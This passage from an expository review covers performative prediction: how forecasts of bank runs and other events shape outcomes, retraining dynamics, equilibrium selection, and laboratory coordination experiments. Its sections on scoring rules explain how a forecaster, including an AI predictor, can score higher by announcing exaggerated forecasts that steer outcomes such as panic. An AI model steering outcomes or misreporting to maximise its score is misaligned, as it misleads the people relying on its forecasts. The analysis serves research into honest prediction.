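In practice, forecasters see outcomes, not probabilities. Treutlein and Hudson point out that if a forecaster adjusts its forecast after each outcome to improve the score it just received, the average adjustment is the stop-gradient step. They also consider training on the average score over all past outcomes, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2018. They show that if f is continuous, g′ is positive, and the forecast converges to a probability strictly between 0 and 1, then that probability is a fixed point.

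Chance then affects which forecast is selected. Suppose the newspaper always announces the share of past banks that suffered a run, which is the best single forecast for its past data under any strictly proper rule. Its data start with one bank that had a run and one that did not, so it announces 50%. The next bank then has a run with probability 47.6%. A run would raise the share to two thirds, above the boundary, and otherwise the share would fall to one third. Each later outcome moves the share by less. In the long run the share converges to 10% or 90%, each with positive probability, so two newspapers with the same method and starting data can end up with different forecasts.

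All this assumes that the forecaster sees every outcome, but a lender sees repayments only from the people it lends to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can give a very different model from retraining on everyone. In the paper's example, applicants' behaviour doesn't depend on the model at all, yet one method selects the largest parameter the lender allows and the other selects the smallest. A lender that rejects a whole group never learns whether its members would have repaid, so a wrong forecast about them can persist however often the lender retrains.

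### Economists on learning

Economists had asked the same question about the public's own forecasts. *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics* (2001), by George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja, is the standard account. The book starts with people who believe the economy follows some rule with a parameter φ. When people act on this belief, the economy follows a rule of the same form with parameter T(φ). An equilibrium is a value of φ for which T(φ) = φ. Suppose φ moves continuously in the direction T(φ) − φ. The equilibrium is expectationally stable, or E-stable, if φ then returns to it after a small disturbance.

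With one parameter, E-stability requires the slope of T to be below 1, the same condition as for learning in small steps. Evans and Honkapohja found that in a wide range of models, E-stability also determines whether people can reach an equilibrium by running ordinary regressions on past data. Each new observation changes a long-run average only slightly, so these people in effect learn in small steps. Economists therefore use E-stability to discard equilibria that learners would not reach. In the bank example, they would discard the fixed point at 0.6 and keep the other two.

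Equilibria that depend on irrelevant events can survive learning. Michael Woodford showed this in *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (1990), using Azariadis's model of an economy with money. People in the model keep separate estimates for periods with and without a sunspot, and adjust them with experience. Woodford gave conditions under which they are certain to end up in an equilibrium where sunspots matter, even if they initially expected almost no difference between the two kinds of period.

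In the bank-run map, a tiny initial difference can grow. Suppose the newspaper keeps one forecast for years with many sunspots, starting at 0.61, and another for all other years, starting at 0.59. After 30 rounds in each kind of year, it announces about 90% in sunspot years and 10% in the others, as the table shows. Both forecasts are accurate, and the newspaper's data now contain strong evidence that sunspots predict bank runs. (In Woodford's model the two estimates also affect each other, because what people do today depends on which kind of period they expect next.) Sunspots would have had no effect if the newspaper had started at 0.5 in both kinds of year, or had never kept separate records.

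### When influence is strong

When the map jumps, as with the deposit guarantee in the first section, there may be no accurate forecast for retraining to settle on. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors give an example in which an event is certain not to happen if the forecast is 1/2 or more, and certain to happen if it is lower. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Similar jumps occur whenever people act only on forecasts above a threshold, as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above some figure.

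If the map is continuous, a stable model exists under mild conditions, but it may be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding one is PPAD-hard when ρ is even slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding it. Finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which is among the hardest problems in the class. The result holds even with a quadratic loss and data that depend linearly on the model.

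Anagnostides and colleagues show why influence slightly above 1 can be enough to make a stable model hard to find. They start with any continuous map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and suppose that the data mostly reproduce the model's own parameters but also move slightly towards T's output. The combined map has the same fixed points as T, but its influence is barely above 1, by an amount that depends on the precision required. They also show that, for any given precision, an approximately stable model can still be found efficiently if the influence is within a narrow band above 1.

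This hardness comes from models with many parameters. A newspaper with a single continuous map can find an accurate forecast efficiently by bisection, but which one it finds depends on where it starts. If it first tests 0.5, it sees runs at 47.6% of banks and concludes that there is a fixed point below 0.5. Ten such tests narrow the range to a width of about 0.001, around 0.1. If it first tests 0.7, it sees runs at 71.8% of banks, searches above 0.7 and arrives at 0.9.

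*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes conditions under which the starting point stops mattering even though predictions strongly influence outcomes. Suppose a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video, and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. The video's quality contributes 2 minutes to average watch time, and its prominence adds 1.5 times the prediction. Starting from a prediction of 0, plain retraining gives 2, 5, 9.5 minutes and so on without limit. If a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction is added to the squared error, each new prediction is the observed average divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the predictions converge to 4 minutes from any start.

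The penalty makes the predictions inaccurate, since visitors watch for 8 minutes. But a video whose quality is worth 3 minutes gets a prediction of 6, so the platform still ranks the two videos correctly. This is what Hardt means by finding the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model.

Hardt's main results concern maps that are straight lines, or their equivalent in many dimensions, which normally have only one fixed point and so leave nothing to select. On the bank-run map, the same kind of penalty does affect selection. With δ = 0.05, the two upper fixed points vanish, and the newspaper ends up announcing about 9.3% from any start, while the true chance of a run is 9.7%. If the penalty instead pulls the forecast towards 1, with δ = 0.1, the forecast ends at about 92% from any start. Whoever designs the penalty therefore in effect chooses between calm and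 panic.

### Mixtures of models

Another way to avoid the hardness is to let the forecaster choose at random among several models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* studies no-regret learners. Over many rounds, such a learner's average loss is at most negligibly higher than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the outcomes that actually occurred. The main theorem is that picking at random among all the models the learner used gives an approximately stable mixture, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces.

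The theorem holds for any map, even a discontinuous one. Many ordinary methods, such as gradient descent with suitable step sizes on a convex loss, have no regret. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, a forecaster who announces the average of all past outcomes soon alternates between exactly 1/2 and slightly less. The event happens after every forecast just below 1/2 and never after a forecast of 1/2, so it happens half the time. No constant forecast would have done better on those outcomes, although anyone who knew the map could have predicted each one with certainty.

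*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of model releases needed. This matters because a large platform may collect plenty of data every day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The method repeatedly cuts down the space of possible models, much as bisection does for a single number. With d parameters and a permitted error of ε, it needs roughly d log(1/ε) releases, whereas with earlier methods the number grew as a power of 1/ε.

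We can infer less about the outcome from a stable mixture than from a stable forecast. Under the quadratic rule, a mixture of constant forecasts is stable if the average squared gap between forecast and true probability is no greater than the variance of the true probabilities. With a single forecast, the true probability does not vary, so the forecast must be exactly accurate to be stable. A mixture can satisfy the condition in many more ways, as some examples from the bank-run map show.

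| Forecasts in the mixture | Average squared gap | Variance of true probabilities | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Always 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0 | No |
| 0.1 and 0.9, equally often | 0 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 0.2 and 0.8, equally often | 0.0011 | 0.11 | Yes |

Neither 0.2 nor 0.8 is accurate, but any constant forecast would do much worse on the pooled outcomes because it could not distinguish the banks with a high chance of a run from those with a low one. So a mixture's stability doesn't tell us whether any forecast in it is accurate, or how often runs occur. If the newspaper randomly picks 0.1 or 0.9 and publishes the result, the draw works like a sunspot, and the mixture is stable however often each forecast is picked.

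Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter definition of regret, which compares the forecaster with someone who knows the true probability f(p) in every round. Under mild conditions, a forecaster has no regret in this sense if and only if the average gap between forecast and true probability shrinks to zero. This rules out using 0.2 and 0.8 permanently, but still allows the forecaster to move between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

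Farina and Perdomo prove that averaging the models in a mixture gives a single stable forecast if the mixture meets a slightly stronger stability condition, the loss is well behaved and ρ is at most 1. For the bank, ρ is about 1.25. An equal mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 meets the stronger condition, but its average, 0.5, is not stable. If a newspaper announced 0.5, there would be runs at 47.6% of banks, and the newspaper would start lowering its forecast towards 0.1.

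## Selection by score: a forecaster that maximises a proper scoring rule

A newspaper that retrains its forecast treats the chance of a run as outside its control. A newspaper that knows the forecast map f can score higher by announcing the performatively optimal forecast, the p that maximises S(p, f(p)).

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that affect outcomes, divides most of the proposed algorithms into those that look for a stable point and those that look for an optimal one, and warns that a stable point may be suboptimal. Optimality may be the better aim for a company that only wants low losses. Oesterheld and colleagues instead consider the people who rely on the forecast, who need the announced probability to match the real one. A stable forecast meets this need, but an optimal one usually does not.

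### Extreme forecasts score better

In the previous section's formula for a strictly proper score, S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p), the honest forecaster's expected score G must be strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. For a fixed announcement p, the expected score is a straight line in the true probability q, and it touches the graph of G at q = p. At every other q, announcing p must have a lower expected score than announcing q, so the line lies below the graph. A curve that lies above all its tangents in this way is strictly convex. Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with the first general result of this kind, in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery with the complete version.

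An accurate forecast has q = p, so its expected score is G(p). Under the quadratic rule, G(p) is −p(1 − p), which is 0 for a forecast of 0 or 1 and −0.25 for a forecast of 1/2. Accurate forecasts score higher when p is near 0 or 1 because the outcome is easier to predict.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score of an accurate forecast is a strictly convex function of the forecast. Among several points, such a function is highest at the first or the last, so the best-scoring accurate forecast is either the lowest or the highest one. No strictly proper rule therefore gives the best score to 60%, the middle of the three accurate forecasts in the bank-run map. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, an accurate forecast that is a weighted average of other accurate forecasts never scores best.

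The quadratic and logarithmic rules are symmetric, meaning they treat an event and its absence alike. Under a symmetric rule, the accurate forecast furthest from 1/2 scores best. For the bank, 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from 1/2 and tie at −0.09 under the quadratic rule, while 0.6 scores −0.24. Regardless of the depositors' interests, a forecaster choosing among accurate forecasts would choose the panic if the upper fixed point were at 0.92, or calm if the lower one were at 0.08 instead.

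Other rules favour one outcome outright. If G(p) = p², the forecaster scores 2p − p² when there is a run and −p² when there is none. This is the quadratic rule plus a bonus of 1 for every run. The bonus wouldn't distort a weather forecast, since the forecaster can't make it rain. But the newspaper can cause runs, and its expected score would be 0.81 if it announced 0.9 and only 0.01 if it announced 0.1. With G(p) = (1 − p)², the forecaster gets the bonus when there is no run, and the two expected scores swap. A designer can use such a rule to select calm, but must first decide that people want calm.

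### Why the best forecast is usually inaccurate

So far the newspaper has chosen only among accurate forecasts, but it can usually score higher by announcing an inaccurate one. In the average quadratic score, −q(1 − q) − (p − q)², a forecaster with influence can also improve the first term, which is the penalty for an unpredictable outcome. Suppose the newspaper announces 0.91 instead of 0.9. The chance of a run rises to about 0.906, so the first term improves from −0.090 to −0.085, while the inaccuracy lowers the score by less than 0.0001.

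The same thing happens under other rules. When p changes and f(p) changes with it, the score changes at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first term is the direction of learning from the previous section, and the second is the effect of the forecaster's influence. At a fixed point the first term is zero, leaving g(p)f′(p). This is also zero if the map happens to be flat there or the fixed point is the forecast at which an honest forecaster scores worst (1/2 for a symmetric rule). Otherwise, a small move in one direction raises the score. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the map is drawn from a suitably smooth random distribution, the probability that a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best forecast is zero.

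The forecaster scores S(p, 1) if the event happens and S(p, 0) if it doesn't. The difference, g(p) = S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), is the forecaster's stake in the event. For example, after announcing 0.9 under the quadratic rule, the newspaper scores −0.01 if there is a run and −0.81 if there is none, so its stake in the run is 0.8.

This puts the forecaster in the position of a trader who holds shares that pay a dollar if some event occurs. A trader who cannot influence the event buys until the price equals the event's probability, so the price reveals the trader's belief. Suppose instead that the trader has 100 shares, the event has a 70% chance, and buying one more share for 71 cents would raise that chance to 70.5%. The trader loses half a cent on the new share but gains half a cent on each of the other 100. So the trader profits by continuing to buy, and the price no longer reveals what the trader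 believes.

The incentive remains when only one forecast would be accurate. In the credit example from the first section, a forecast of p led to default with probability 0.2 + 0.5p, so the only accurate forecast was 0.4. Under the quadratic rule, this forecast has an expected score of −0.24. A forecast of 0 has an expected score of −0.20, because the borrower then gets a cheaper loan and defaults with probability only 0.2. Under the logarithmic rule, the best forecast is about 0.176, and the borrower then defaults with probability 0.288.

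Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule has this problem. Their proof starts with the map f(p) = p, under which every forecast comes true and a given forecast always scores lower than some more extreme one. They then pull all outcomes slightly towards the given forecast, which becomes the only accurate one. The more extreme forecast is now slightly inaccurate, but it still scores higher if the pull is weak enough.

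Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found a formula for the best report under the quadratic rule when the map is a straight line. If p* is the accurate forecast and the slope α is below 1/2, the forecaster should announce

p* + α(2p* − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. With α = 0.25, a forecaster whose accurate forecast would be 70% announces 80%, and the event happens 72.5% of the time. If the accurate forecast is 30%, the forecaster announces 20%. At 50%, honesty is best.

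The exaggeration depends on forecasts making the outcomes they predict more likely. Chan also considers confident forecasts that make the outcome less certain, such as a forecast of an easy election win that keeps the favourite's supporters at home. The report with the highest expected score is then too cautious, because a confident one would make the result harder to predict.

### The best forecast of a bank run

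The next table gives the newspaper's average score for several announcements in the bank-run map. It includes the best announcement under each rule and the best one near the calm end.

| Announced p | Resulting f(p) | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | −0.081 | −∞ |
| 0.031 | 0.082 | −0.078 | −0.314 |
| 0.055 | 0.086 | −0.080 | −0.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.090 | −0.325 |
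| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.240 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.090 | −0.325 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | −0.060 | −0.252 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 | −∞ |

Under the quadratic rule, the newspaper does best by announcing that a run is certain. About 946 of every 1,000 banks then suffer a run, compared with 100 if it had announced 10%. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who calls something certain and is wrong, so under that rule the newspaper does best by announcing about 97%.

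Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate and score equally, but if the newspaper may exaggerate, it scores higher by exaggerating towards panic. The map from the forecast to the chance of a run is steeper at 0.9 than at 0.1, so exaggeration has more effect there. Raising the forecast from 0.9 to 1 raises the chance of a run by 4.6 points, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 reduces the chance by only 1.9 points.

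A reader who checked the newspaper's record would find its forecasts only slightly off, by 5.4 points under the quadratic rule and 3.6 under the logarithmic rule. The harm to depositors comes almost entirely from which outcome the newspaper selected.

### How inaccurate the best forecast can be

When the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two parts of the slope must cancel. Rearranging them gives the error:

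p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The error grows with the forecaster's influence, f′, and with its stake relative to g′, which measures how heavily the rule penalises inaccuracy. If the best forecast is 0 or 1, the error is at most this large.

For the quadratic rule, g/g′ is p − 1/2, so if the probability of the outcome changes with the announcement at a slope of at most L, the announcement differs from the resulting probability by at most L/2. For the logarithmic rule, the limit is about 0.224L. If L is 0.25, these limits are 12.5 and 5.6 percentage points. When L is below 1, there is only one accurate forecast, and Oesterheld and colleagues bound the announcement's distance from it by dividing the same limits by 1 − L. With L = 0.25, that distance is at most 16.7 points under the quadratic rule and 7.5 under the logarithmic rule.

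The bound on distance becomes useless as L approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a map that is 0.024 + 0.97p up to p = 0.8 and stays at 0.8 above that. The only accurate forecast is 80%, which scores −0.16 under the quadratic rule. But a forecaster who announces 0 lowers the probability to 2.4% and scores −0.024. This forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points but makes a likely event rare, so accuracy is a poor guide to how much a forecaster has steered the outcome.

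Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors might be in practice. With two outcomes and linear maps, the worst errors they found reached the theoretical limits for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper slopes the worst errors shrank, because the outcome's probability is then close to almost any forecast.

They also generated 1,000 random linear maps for events with five possible outcomes and searched for the best report under the quadratic rule. They abandoned 52 searches that had not finished after two minutes, which left 948 maps. They measured each error as the square root of the sum of squared errors across the five probabilities.

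| Distance from the best report to | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| The accurate forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Overstating the probability of one outcome by about 7 percentage points and understating another by the same amount gives an error of 0.1. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with the accurate forecast's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31).

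These averages depend on how the simulation draws its maps, and nobody knows whether real publics react in a similar way. The simulations also give no information about how often a forecaster would choose a harmful self-fulfilling forecast over a harmless one, because linear maps almost always have a single fixed point.

### Changing the scoring rule

The error formula implies that a scoring rule that keeps g/g′ small at every forecast also keeps the error small. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is always 1/K, and the error is at most L/K. The steepest slope of the bank-run map is L = 1.245, so a K of 124.5 keeps the newspaper's forecast within one percentage point of the actual probability of a run. The newspaper would announce about 91.3%, and a run would follow 90.8% of the time.

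This rule makes the newspaper nearly honest, but it always rewards the newspaper for a run, so the newspaper still selects panic. The mirror image of the rule rewards calm instead. The newspaper would then announce about 9.5%, and 9.8% of banks would have runs. Designers who tune a rule this way must therefore still choose which outcome to reward.

The rule is also impractical. A forecaster who misreports by a given small amount loses e^(K/3) times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/3. In the bank example, guaranteeing accuracy within ten percentage points makes this ratio about 63, and guaranteeing it within one point makes the ratio about 10¹⁸. Oesterheld and colleagues expect that an AI system trained on such a rule could learn to predict much better in one part of the probability range than in another.

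They proved that no other rule for two outcomes avoids this. If a rule guarantees an error below ε for every map with slopes up to L, its stakes must vary by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/ε. The proof considers steeply falling maps, like those of self-defeating forecasts, that cross the diagonal at different places. The rule can hold the forecaster close to each crossing only if its stake grows by a fixed proportion over every short stretch. With L = 1 and a permitted error of one point, the stake must grow by at least 50% every two points over roughly half the range, which compounds to a factor of about 58 over 20 points.

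With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors, however uneven its stakes, because the extra outcome gives the forecaster a second direction in which to misreport. For three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and curves can be drawn through the points at which an honest forecaster would earn the same score. The proof by Oesterheld and colleagues uses a map from reports to real probabilities in which moving the report along one of these curves pushes the real probabilities across it, towards higher scores. The forecaster loses less score by misreporting than it gains from this push. For forecasters with little influence, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence.

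### Paying only for accuracy

Another approach is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose penalising the forecaster only for the gap between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it. Under the quadratic rule this penalty is (p − f(p))², which is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster has no reason to exaggerate. It also has no reason to prefer the fixed point at 10% to the one at 90%, so something else must determine which one it reports.

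The difficulty is that whoever pays the forecaster sees outcomes, not probabilities, and cannot estimate the gap from one outcome. Boeken and colleagues show that two outcomes under the same forecast are enough. If a share r of n similar banks suffer runs after an announcement of p, the estimated charge is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

Suppose the newspaper announces a 0.9 probability of a run at each of two banks, and this is the true probability. The charge is 0.01 if both have runs, −0.09 (a payment to the newspaper) if one does, and 0.81 if neither does. These outcomes have probabilities of 81%, 18% and 1%, so the average charge is zero. If the newspaper announces 1 instead, the average charge is 0.0029. The estimate can be very noisy without changing the incentive, provided the forecaster cares only about the average charge. But the method needs at least two events that respond to the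 forecast in the same way, which rules out a single election or a run at one particular bank.

Boeken and colleagues also studied conditional forecasts, which state a probability for each action people might take in response. In the first section's deposit guarantee example, no single forecast could be accurate, because a run had a 70% chance without the guarantee and a 20% chance with it. A forecaster who publishes both figures is right whatever the government does. But Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules don't reliably reward accurate conditional forecasts when nothing restricts how the forecasts affect the action.

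Suppose the government will grant the guarantee only if the published figures imply that it would cut the chance of a run by at least 60 percentage points. The honest figures are 70% without the guarantee and 20% with it, a cut of only 50 points, so the government does nothing and the forecaster scores −0.21 on average under the quadratic rule. If the forecaster instead claims that the chance without a guarantee is 85%, the government grants one. The forecaster then scores −0.16 on average for its accurate figure of 20%, and the false figure is never tested because it applies only if there is no guarantee.

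A later talk by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026), *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, gives a case where even the tested forecast, the one for the action taken, is false. An event has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. A forecaster who reports close to those figures brings about the first action and scores −0.25 on average. The forecaster does better by reporting 40% for both, which brings about the second action and scores −0.21 on average, although the event's true chance is then 25%.

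### What the forecaster must know

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f and that whoever sets the scoring rule does not. Someone who knew f could calculate the accurate forecasts and choose one without the forecaster's help. The forecaster needs far more information than a newspaper that retrains, which only has to count runs. To find the announcement about the bank that scores best, the forecaster must know what would happen if it declared a run certain, even if no newspaper has ever done so.

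A forecaster might know only how small changes to its current forecast affect its score, including through the forecast's influence on the outcome. If it keeps moving in whichever direction raises the score, it can get stuck before it reaches the best forecast. In the bank-run map under the quadratic rule, it ends at 3.1% if it starts below about 51.6%, and at 100% if it starts above. The starting point also matters in retraining, but the boundary is different. A newspaper that starts at 55% ends at 10% if it simply retrains, but at 100% if it takes small steps to raise its full score.

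The map also describes the forecaster's beliefs, which may be wrong or uncertain. Oesterheld and colleagues handle uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose the newspaper thinks there is a 50% chance that readers will react as the bank-run map describes, and a 50% chance that they will ignore the forecast, in which case the chance of a run is 10%. If it announces a certain run, it now expects one with a probability of only 52.3%, which would give it a very poor score. This doubt about its own credibility makes the newspaper select calm instead of panic. Its best announcement under the quadratic rule falls to about 5%, and it then expects a run with a probability of about 9%.

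## What people do in coordination experiments

In a laboratory, experimenters can fix the payoffs, control what each person sees, and observe which equilibrium people reach. The first well-known results suggested that risk dominance was the best guide to which equilibrium that would be. Later experiments have complicated this conclusion, and some raise doubts about whether private noise helps select an equilibrium at all.

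### Large groups, pairs and first rounds

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had 107 students play a game in groups of 14 to 16. Each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, but each student earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and 70 cents if all choose 1. In the first round 31% chose 7. By the tenth round 72% chose 1, and no large group ever settled on a higher level. Pairs who played the same game usually reached the best equilibrium.

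A student who chooses 7 gets only 10 cents if anyone else chooses 1, while choosing 1 always pays 70 cents. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, this is the many-player stag hunt from the earlier sections, and choosing 7 pays more on average only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above one half. Risk dominance and global games both predict that large groups will play safe, and they did. With two players, neither the best nor the worst equilibrium risk-dominates the other, and pairs settled on the better one.

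History mattered more when payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil rewarded players for matching the median, and groups always ended up at an equilibrium determined by their first-round median. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991), Crawford argued that the traditional criteria for choosing among equilibria do not explain the original results, and proposed that players adapt to what they have seen.

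Groups that start badly may also contain more cautious people, which makes it easy to overstate the effect of history. To avoid this problem, Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, assigned precedents at random in variants of the stag hunt. Bad precedents made it harder to reach the good equilibrium, but the effect was smaller than it had appeared from groups' own histories. Differences in attitudes to risk accounted for some of the gap.

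### Stag hunts

The stag hunt tests risk dominance more cleanly because it has only two players and two actions. In the first such experiment, in 1992, Russell Cooper and colleagues used payoffs that made the safe action risk-dominant, and players overwhelmingly chose it.

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, collected the data from this experiment and seven later ones, with 970 subjects. They compared the games by the size of hunting's basin of attraction, the highest probability of the other player playing safe at which hunting is still the best reply. Hunting is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than 1/2. In the investment game, the basin of investing has size θ.

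In the two treatments where hunting was risk-dominant, most subjects were hunting by the eighth round. Where playing safe was risk-dominant, the share hunting ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions. Most of these older games had basins between 0.2 and 0.33, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. They had 70 students play 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Two hunters got 90 points each and two players who stayed safe got 60 each, while the payoffs from mismatched choices varied. The table shows nine of the 16 games.

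| Size of hunting's basin | Hunting in round 1 | Hunting in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.47 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.69 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.77 | 84% | 97% |

A larger basin generally led to more hunting, and experience strengthened the pattern. But 1/2 was not a threshold, since more people hunted in the game with a basin of 0.20 than in the one with 0.53, perhaps because a lone hunter gave up 20 points in the first game and 40 in the second. When the basin was close to 1/2, the same payoffs could also lead to different outcomes. In the game with a basin of 0.57, more than 90% of subjects in one session ended up hunting, and fewer than 20% in another.

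Choices also depended on whether a game was shown alone or alongside others. In the game with a basin of 0.38, only 20% of students were hunting by the last round when the game was one of 16 on the screen. When other students played that game by itself, hunting spread with experience and became common, even though playing safe was risk-dominant. This is some of the best evidence for payoff dominance in two-player games. Dal Bó and colleagues found that choices in one game also depended, at least at first, on how attractive hunting was in the games shown next to it.

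Risk aversion doesn't explain the results. The experimenters told another 70 students that their points would be their percentage chance of winning $35. A player who wants the best chance of winning should then maximise expected points, however much they dislike risk. These students behaved almost exactly like the others.

### Currency attacks with public and private information

Frank Heinemann, who had corrected Morris and Shin's formula for currency attacks, also tested the theory behind it with Nagel and Ockenfels. They recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona and ran 25 sessions of 15 players. They reported the experiment in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), later published as *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004).

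For each decision, the computer drew a number Y between 10 and 90. Each player chose between a sure payoff T and attacking, which paid Y if enough others attacked and nothing otherwise. Fewer attackers were needed when Y was higher. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each player saw a private signal within 10 points of it. Each player made 160 decisions, half with T = 20 and half with T = 50.

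In both kinds of session, about 92% of inexperienced players' choices in a round fitted a sensible threshold, meaning that they attacked above some number and took the sure payoff below it. The next table compares their average thresholds with the predictions. It gives the global-game predictions for private signals as noisy as those in the experiment and, in brackets, for the limit as the noise vanishes.

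| Attackers needed at Y = 40 | T | Payoff dominance | Global game | Observed, private | Observed, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 15 | 20 | 20 | 41.8 (44.0) | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 10 of 15 | 50 | 50 | 66.0 (64.0) | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| 6 of 15 | 20 | 20 | 32.4 (33.3) | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 6 of 15 | 50 | 50 | 61.0 (60.0) | 55.2 | 53.0 |

With T = 20 and private signals, the theory of global games predicted behavior very well. With T = 50, players attacked at much lower values of Y than the theory predicts and came close to payoff dominance. But payoff dominance can't explain why players required a higher Y to attack at T = 20 when an attack needed more people to succeed, because its threshold depends only on T. Groups that had already played with T = 50, where successful attacks needed fewer people, used thresholds about five points lower at T = 20 than groups that started with T = 20. Heinemann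 and colleagues suggest that early success had made them trust one another more.

The last column counts against the claim that private noise selects the equilibrium. When everyone sees Y, attacking and not attacking are both equilibria over a wide range, from 20 to 76 in the first row. If only private noise could select between them, the threshold at which attacks began to succeed should have varied widely across groups with public information. In fact it varied about as much as it did across groups with private information. The standard deviation of the threshold across sessions was 4.5 with public information and 4.0 with private in the first row's setting, and 2.2 and 2.8 in the second's. Within a session, outcomes were if anything slightly easier to predict when Y was public.

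Removing the private noise consistently lowered the threshold for a successful attack by about 2.5 points. Publishing the state of the economy therefore made successful attacks slightly more likely but no more erratic.

Heinemann and colleagues think that players were guessing how likely others were to attack. If each player thought that every other player would independently attack with probability 2/3, the resulting thresholds would come within two points of the observed ones in 64% of the public-information cases, compared with 18% for the global-game limit. However, they chose 2/3 because it fitted these data, so a new experiment would have to test it.

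An earlier experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Nagel and Roc Armenter gives more support to risk dominance. Their players converged to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in that game also guaranteed the best minimum payoff. But they did so whether their information was public or private, so this result doesn't show that private noise is needed either.

### When signals become more precise

Varying the size of the private errors is a stronger test. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino (2020) did this with 202 students at New York University, who played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. Investing cost 18. If both players invested and the state θ was positive, each received θ, while a lone investor received nothing unless θ was at least 100. The efficient rule is to invest whenever θ is above 18, and the risk-dominant threshold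 is 36.

The computer drew θ from a normal distribution with a mean of 50, well above the cost. In theory, players with poor signals should rely mostly on this mean and invest readily, and their threshold should rise towards 36 as their signals improve. In the experiment, players' thresholds tended to fall as their signals improved.

| Standard deviation of private errors | Predicted threshold | Observed | Observed when players also reported beliefs |
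|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 36.2 | 39.9 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| 0 (θ is public) | Several equilibria | 21.1 | Not tested |

When both players knew θ, more than 77% of them used exactly the efficient threshold of 18. With very precise private signals, players moved their thresholds towards 18 and away from the risk-dominant 36. They earned an average of 34.5 tokens a round, more than the 23.6 expected in the theoretical equilibrium.

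In some sessions, Szkup and Trevino used a quadratic scoring rule to reward players for reporting accurate beliefs. Players estimated θ well, especially when their signals were precise. Their beliefs about their partners were further from the theory. With precise signals, they thought their partners were more likely to invest than the equilibrium implied, and with imprecise signals, less likely. These beliefs were close to what the partners did. The optimism was self-fulfilling because players who expected their partners to invest did so themselves at lower signals.

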